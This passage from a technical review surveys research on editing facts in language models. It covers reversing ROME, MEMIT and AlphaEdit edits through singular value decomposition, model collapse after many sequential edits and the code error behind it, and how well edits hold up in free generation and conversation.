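Youssef and colleagues studied this situation using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices (each the product of two vectors), ordered by size. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, and they expected it to be large enough to appear among the biggest terms. In GPT2-XL, the biggest term pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their method therefore deletes the k biggest terms and keeps the rest, which requires no training or information about the edit.

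They tested this on 310 facts from CounterFact, editing each separately with ROME, and measured how often the model's most probable next token matched the original model's. At the best value of k, the tokens matched 94.5% of the time for GPT2-XL, 80.0% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. They found the best k by comparing the results with the original model, which a real user could not do. The choice of k matters, since deleting only one term from Llama 3 produced matching tokens just 5.5% of the time.

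Removing the edit was easier than recovering the original output. With the best k for Llama 3, the model gave the edited answer only 6.5% of the time, but its next token still differed from the original in 20% of cases. Other editing methods were harder to reverse. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, the next token matched the original in at most 54.9% of cases. For AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect existing facts, the best match rate on Llama 3 was 64%, which required deleting 2,162 terms.

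Unlike Li and colleagues' metrics, next-token agreement measures only whether the top token is the same. The three-answer example above would therefore count as full agreement, although one correct answer became less likely and the balance shifted. The top token also may not contain the fact. The original Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the reversed model continued it with "for the New York Jets". These count as agreement because both begin with "for".

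Youssef and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This measure is closer to Li and colleagues' distortion, but it covers all tokens, not just the correct answers. It fell from 11.57 to 0.22 for GPT-J and from 8.99 to 1.53 for Qwen2.5, so much of the original distribution also came back.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

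Deleting the biggest terms removes useful edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 while keeping the rest. They shrank individual entries in the biggest terms by learned amounts instead of deleting whole terms. They assumed the original model was unavailable, so they trained these amounts to make the model imitate the edited model with its biggest terms deleted.

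They compared this with re-editing the 50 facts, using either AlphaEdit or, in an appendix, the method that made the original edits. The table shows the percentage of the selected CounterFact facts for which the next token matched the original model's, averaged over two runs.

| Original edits | Before reversal | Re-edited with AlphaEdit | Re-edited with the original method | Jiang and colleagues' method |
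|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT2-XL | 21 | 85 | 87 | 96 |
| ROME on Mistral-7B | 31 | 81 | 73 | 84 |
| ROME on Llama 3 8B | 28 | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| MEMIT on Mistral-7B | 24 | 65 | 29 | 62 |
| MEMIT on Llama 3 8B | 21 | 59 | 10 | 59 |
| AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B | 26 | 51 | 51 | 50 |

Re-editing with the original method is the closest of these tests to RoundEdit, but Jiang and colleagues train toward the reference model's whole next-token distribution, not toward one old answer as RoundEdit does. ROME's 87% on GPT2-XL suggests that re-editing can work fairly well with this target, although the result can't be compared directly with RoundEdit's because the measures differ.

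When MEMIT was used to re-edit Llama 3, the model's match with the original fell from 21% to 10%. Re-editing the same model with AlphaEdit brought the match to 59%, so the fall was not because the original outputs were unrecoverable. For Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit, the reference model matched the original on only 51% of the selected facts, so methods that imitate the reference model were unlikely to do much better.

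Jiang and colleagues measured the 96% in the first row on the same rephrased prompts they had used to train the reversal. On the prompts used to make the edits, agreement rose from 0% to only 59%. The reversal also changed the model's output on 26% of the edits it was supposed to keep, compared with 15% for re-editing with AlphaEdit.

The results also depend heavily on the dataset. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, Jiang and colleagues' method raised agreement from 18% to 98% on zsRE, but only from 35% to 40% on CounterFact. Reversal was harder still when the model contained 1,000 edits. With MEMIT on Llama 3 and CounterFact facts, agreement on the 50 selected facts was 0% before reversal. Re-editing with AlphaEdit left it at 0%, while Jiang and colleagues' method raised it to 30%.

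## How models hold up after many edits and in ordinary use

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

Gupta and colleagues wrote their samples of 1,000 unrelated facts into GPT2-XL and GPT-J. As they went, they checked whether new edits still worked, whether earlier ones held, and how well the model did on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

At first, almost every ROME edit succeeded, but neighbouring facts slowly changed, some earlier edits stopped working, and scores on the language tasks drifted down. Gupta and colleagues call this gradual forgetting. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model suddenly collapsed. It lost nearly all the earlier edits and failed at the language tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

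The other methods failed at different speeds. MEND lost earlier edits almost immediately. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move also forgot earlier edits quickly but never collapsed suddenly. MEMIT lasted longest. In a run of 2,000 edits to GPT-J, it forgot roughly a third as many facts as ROME, and its sudden collapse began after about 1,400 edits. GPT-J kept its task scores under MEMIT, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

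Gupta and colleagues traced the collapse under ROME to single edits, which they call disabling edits. A disabling edit broke the model even when it was the first edit. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did (3.339 × 10⁻⁴ against 8.156 × 10⁻⁷). Gupta and colleagues concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". By contrast, the edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm when they made it first on a fresh model.

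### The error in ROME's code

Two months later, members of the same group corrected that conclusion. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that the disabling edits came from a mistake in ROME's published code, not from the method itself.

ROME's formula uses the averaged key, k\*, throughout. The code used it in some places, but in others it used k°, the key from the plain prompt with no random text in front. The update it computed was

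(v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

In the correct formula, the denominator is (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, which is always positive. With two different keys, k\* and k°, it becomes (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°, which can be close to zero and make the update enormous. The edit still works on its own prompt, and so passes the reliability test, because multiplying the new weights by k° gives exactly v\*. But the output for any other key k moves by a multiple of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°, which is huge for most keys when the denominator is tiny, so the edit can disable the model.

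Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mistake and explained why it affects only a few facts. In GPT2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. Nearly all the harmful edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. Because tokens in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, the first token has no context, and its activations are very different from those of later tokens. The plain key for such a subject is therefore far from the averaged key.

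Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also had 21 harmful edits of another kind, in which the subject ends in a period. Yang and colleagues don't explain why these edits were harmful.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. Yang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. With the original code, the worst edit raised GPT2-XL's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. With the corrected code, the worst edit raised it only to 71. However, the corrected code inserted only 5% of these facts successfully in GPT2-XL and 31% in GPT-J, because a plain prompt still produces the unusual key. Putting random text in front of the test prompt raised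 success to 100% in both models, but the edits still worked on reworded prompts only 17% of the time in GPT2-XL and 33% in GPT-J.

With the corrected code, the *Rebuilding ROME* researchers made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. At the end, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% for the original code. (A model that has lost its knowledge should score about 50% by chance.) But the model edited with the corrected code kept only 59.5% of neighbouring facts, compared with 80.6% when the researchers made the same edits separately.

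The claim that some single ROME edits unavoidably destroy a model was therefore wrong, but the finding of gradual forgetting still holds. Gupta and colleagues say that general abilities still decline with the corrected code. The correction doesn't explain MEMIT's collapse either, since no single edit caused it.

### Protecting existing knowledge

GPT2-XL and GPT-J were already dated by 2024, and later work mostly uses newer models such as Llama 3. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed AlphaEdit, the best-known method from this period, to keep each update from changing knowledge the model should preserve.

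Let K₀ be the matrix of keys for that knowledge, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. Before adding an update Δ to the weights, AlphaEdit multiplies it by a matrix P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. The new weights then give

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

so the preserved keys retrieve the same values as before, however large Δ is. To build P, AlphaEdit finds the directions that the preserved keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A separate penalty protects the keys of earlier edits.

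In practice, the protection is only approximate, because an eigenvalue below 0.01 may not be zero and K₀ covers only a sample of what the model knows. AlphaEdit also cannot write a new fact whose key k lies entirely in the protected directions, because then Pk = 0 and no update can change the value retrieved for k.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring facts was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model, so a good deal of knowledge outside the sample changed. Its advantage over MEMIT depends on the model, since on GPT-J MEMIT's success rate was 98.6%, almost as high as AlphaEdit's.

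Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these success rates at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, the success rates of all four models they tested had fallen to 48% or 49%, about chance level. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones had also dropped sharply.

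However, one of their results is hard to believe. GPT-J scored 48.3% after 5,000 edits but 97.8% after 10,000. The second score covers all 10,000 facts, so at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have been correct by then. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J recovered. It seems more likely that the 5,000-edit measurement was faulty than that GPT-J regained thousands of lost facts.

They also tried AlphaEdit on other model families. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success and a small loss of neighbouring facts, but reached only 45.3% on Gemma-2. They suggest that Gemma-2's extra normalization step after the feed-forward block distorts the update. On Phi-3, AlphaEdit scored 48.9%, but the unedited Phi-3 had already scored 46.4%, while other unedited models scored between 8% and 22%. This suggests a problem with the test on Phi-3, so the result is little evidence of how well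 AlphaEdit works.

### Why the damage builds up

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identified overfitting as one of two likely causes of gradual damage. Llama 3 8B gives facts it learned in training an average probability of 0.49, but AlphaEdit raised the average for edited facts to 0.75, and a batch version of ROME raised it to 0.99.

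The edited weights also keep growing. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT had made the edited matrices more than ten times their original size, and AlphaEdit had doubled them. A transformer adds the outputs of all its layers, so layers with larger weights have more influence on the result. With MEMIT, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total size of these outputs. This helps the edits succeed but weakens the other layers' influence.

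Their method, ENCORE, addresses both causes. It stops optimizing an edit once the new answer is the most probable, and it penalizes moving the weights away from their original values. The table gives their scores, in percent, after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
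| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

The phrase "without model degradation" in the paper's title refers to the average score on six general tasks, which ENCORE kept close to the unedited model's. It doesn't cover neighbouring facts, on which the unedited model scores about 89%.

Making edits one at a time is harder than making them in batches. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, even though writing 10,000 facts at once worked. They therefore looked for a way to make single edits that add up to the same weights as one large batch. For a new fact with key k and value v, the update is

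W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where A is a running total that includes the preserved keys and every edited key so far, and λ₁ sets how heavily new facts count. The keys and values must come from the original model, so the user has to keep a copy of it. The match with batch editing is exact only if the edited layers don't affect each other, which is not the case for standard MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues also proved limits on how large the weights can grow. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does. With the batch-equivalent update, they stay below a fixed bound. The proof assumes that keys and corrections stay limited in size, which is no longer true when a model is close to collapse.

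After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still had 91.3% of edits right, and the model's MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. Locality on CounterFact was only 8.8%, but it was already as low as 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Without a score for the unedited model, we can't tell how much of this weakness the editing caused.

Other researchers have reported even longer runs of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link a model's general abilities to the largest singular directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. By protecting those directions, they substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several methods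 that hold up over many edits rescale each edit using running statistics from earlier ones. With these methods, early edits can help later ones succeed. *MEMOIR* (2025) stores edits in a separate memory module instead of overwriting the original weights, and was tested on up to 15,000 edits.

These results mostly concern short facts, and longer edits do more damage. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits written as free text on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With two existing methods, the model's scores on three language tasks fell to almost zero after 100 edits, while with the paper's own method they stayed within 1 to 2 points of the unedited model's scores through 500 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every editing method it compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined, though at different points.

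### Half a million real updates

CounterFact's edits are deliberately false, while most practical uses of editing involve real changes. For *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), Thede, Roth and colleagues collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

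Thede and colleagues found that the original ROME, the corrected ROME and MEMIT all collapsed within a few hundred updates on Llama 2 7B. The corrected ROME had lasted much longer on GPT-J, through 5,000 edits, but that test used a different model and different facts, and it only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. WISE, which keeps edited weights separate from the originals, avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or ENCORE, so newer methods might hold up better.

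Two general-purpose techniques did better. The first was retrieval, which saves each question and answer in a database and adds the two closest matches to the prompt. Accuracy was almost perfect on the updated questions, as expected, since the database contained those exact questions, but it was also 78.6% on rewordings. Response time at most doubled. Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updated facts, because it found both facts only 10% of the time.

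The second was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. On its own, it worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined. Averaging the new matrices with the earlier ones after each round of updates made it more stable, and this version beat all the specialized editing methods over the full set of updates.

### Writing out a full answer

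Even a single edit works less well when the model has to generate the whole answer itself. In most editing tests, the model predicts each token after being given the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. Suppose an edit should make the model output that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Even if the model gets "Horacio" wrong, it is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola". Testers also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they miss cases where the model gives the right name and then contradicts it.

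In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed both aids. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, let the model respond freely, and had another language model judge the responses. Across six methods on Llama 2 7B, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. Scores on CounterFact and zsRE also fell sharply, so the change in testing explains most of the drop, rather than harder questions.

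The average understates how well some methods did because GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory, scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. Their scores were low mainly because the models added false information after the right answer. The other four methods averaged 52%, and the corrected ROME reached 69.1% on Llama 3 8B. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%.

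*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion after testing editing methods on more than 6,000 false statements that models had actually produced, across nine subject areas. The tests included whether a correction still holds when a question is reworded and whether the model can reason with it, and most methods had limited success.

### Edited facts in conversation

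Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested whether edits last through a conversation. They used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits to Llama 2 7B, one at a time, and had GPT-4 chat with each edited model about related topics without giving away the new answer. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to the original fact, often after stating the new one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either answer.

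Human annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the conversations. One model generated the claim that the United Kingdom borders China. An unedited Llama 2 would presumably hallucinate in some of these conversations too, so editing may not account for the whole 78%.

In a larger test, Ma and colleagues changed the prompt in ways common in real use. The table shows the percentage of the time that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the new answer for CounterFact edits. IKE is the in-context method.

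| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit's own prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| A simple rewording | 74.7 | 78.2 | 98.0 |
| The edit's own prompt after a passage about the subject | 55.7 | 81.2 | 93.2 |
| A pronoun instead of the subject's name, after the same passage | 21.3 | 39.6 | 83.5 |
| The user doubts the answer | 16.9 | 24.2 | 1.3 |

ROME and MEMIT did especially badly when a pronoun replaced the subject's name, which fits how they store facts, since the key comes from the name. In-context editing did much better when the wording changed, but the new fact almost never held up when the user questioned it. Most of these edits insert false facts, so a model that drops one may be returning to what it learned in training. The test therefore can't show whether the model would drop a true correction as easily.
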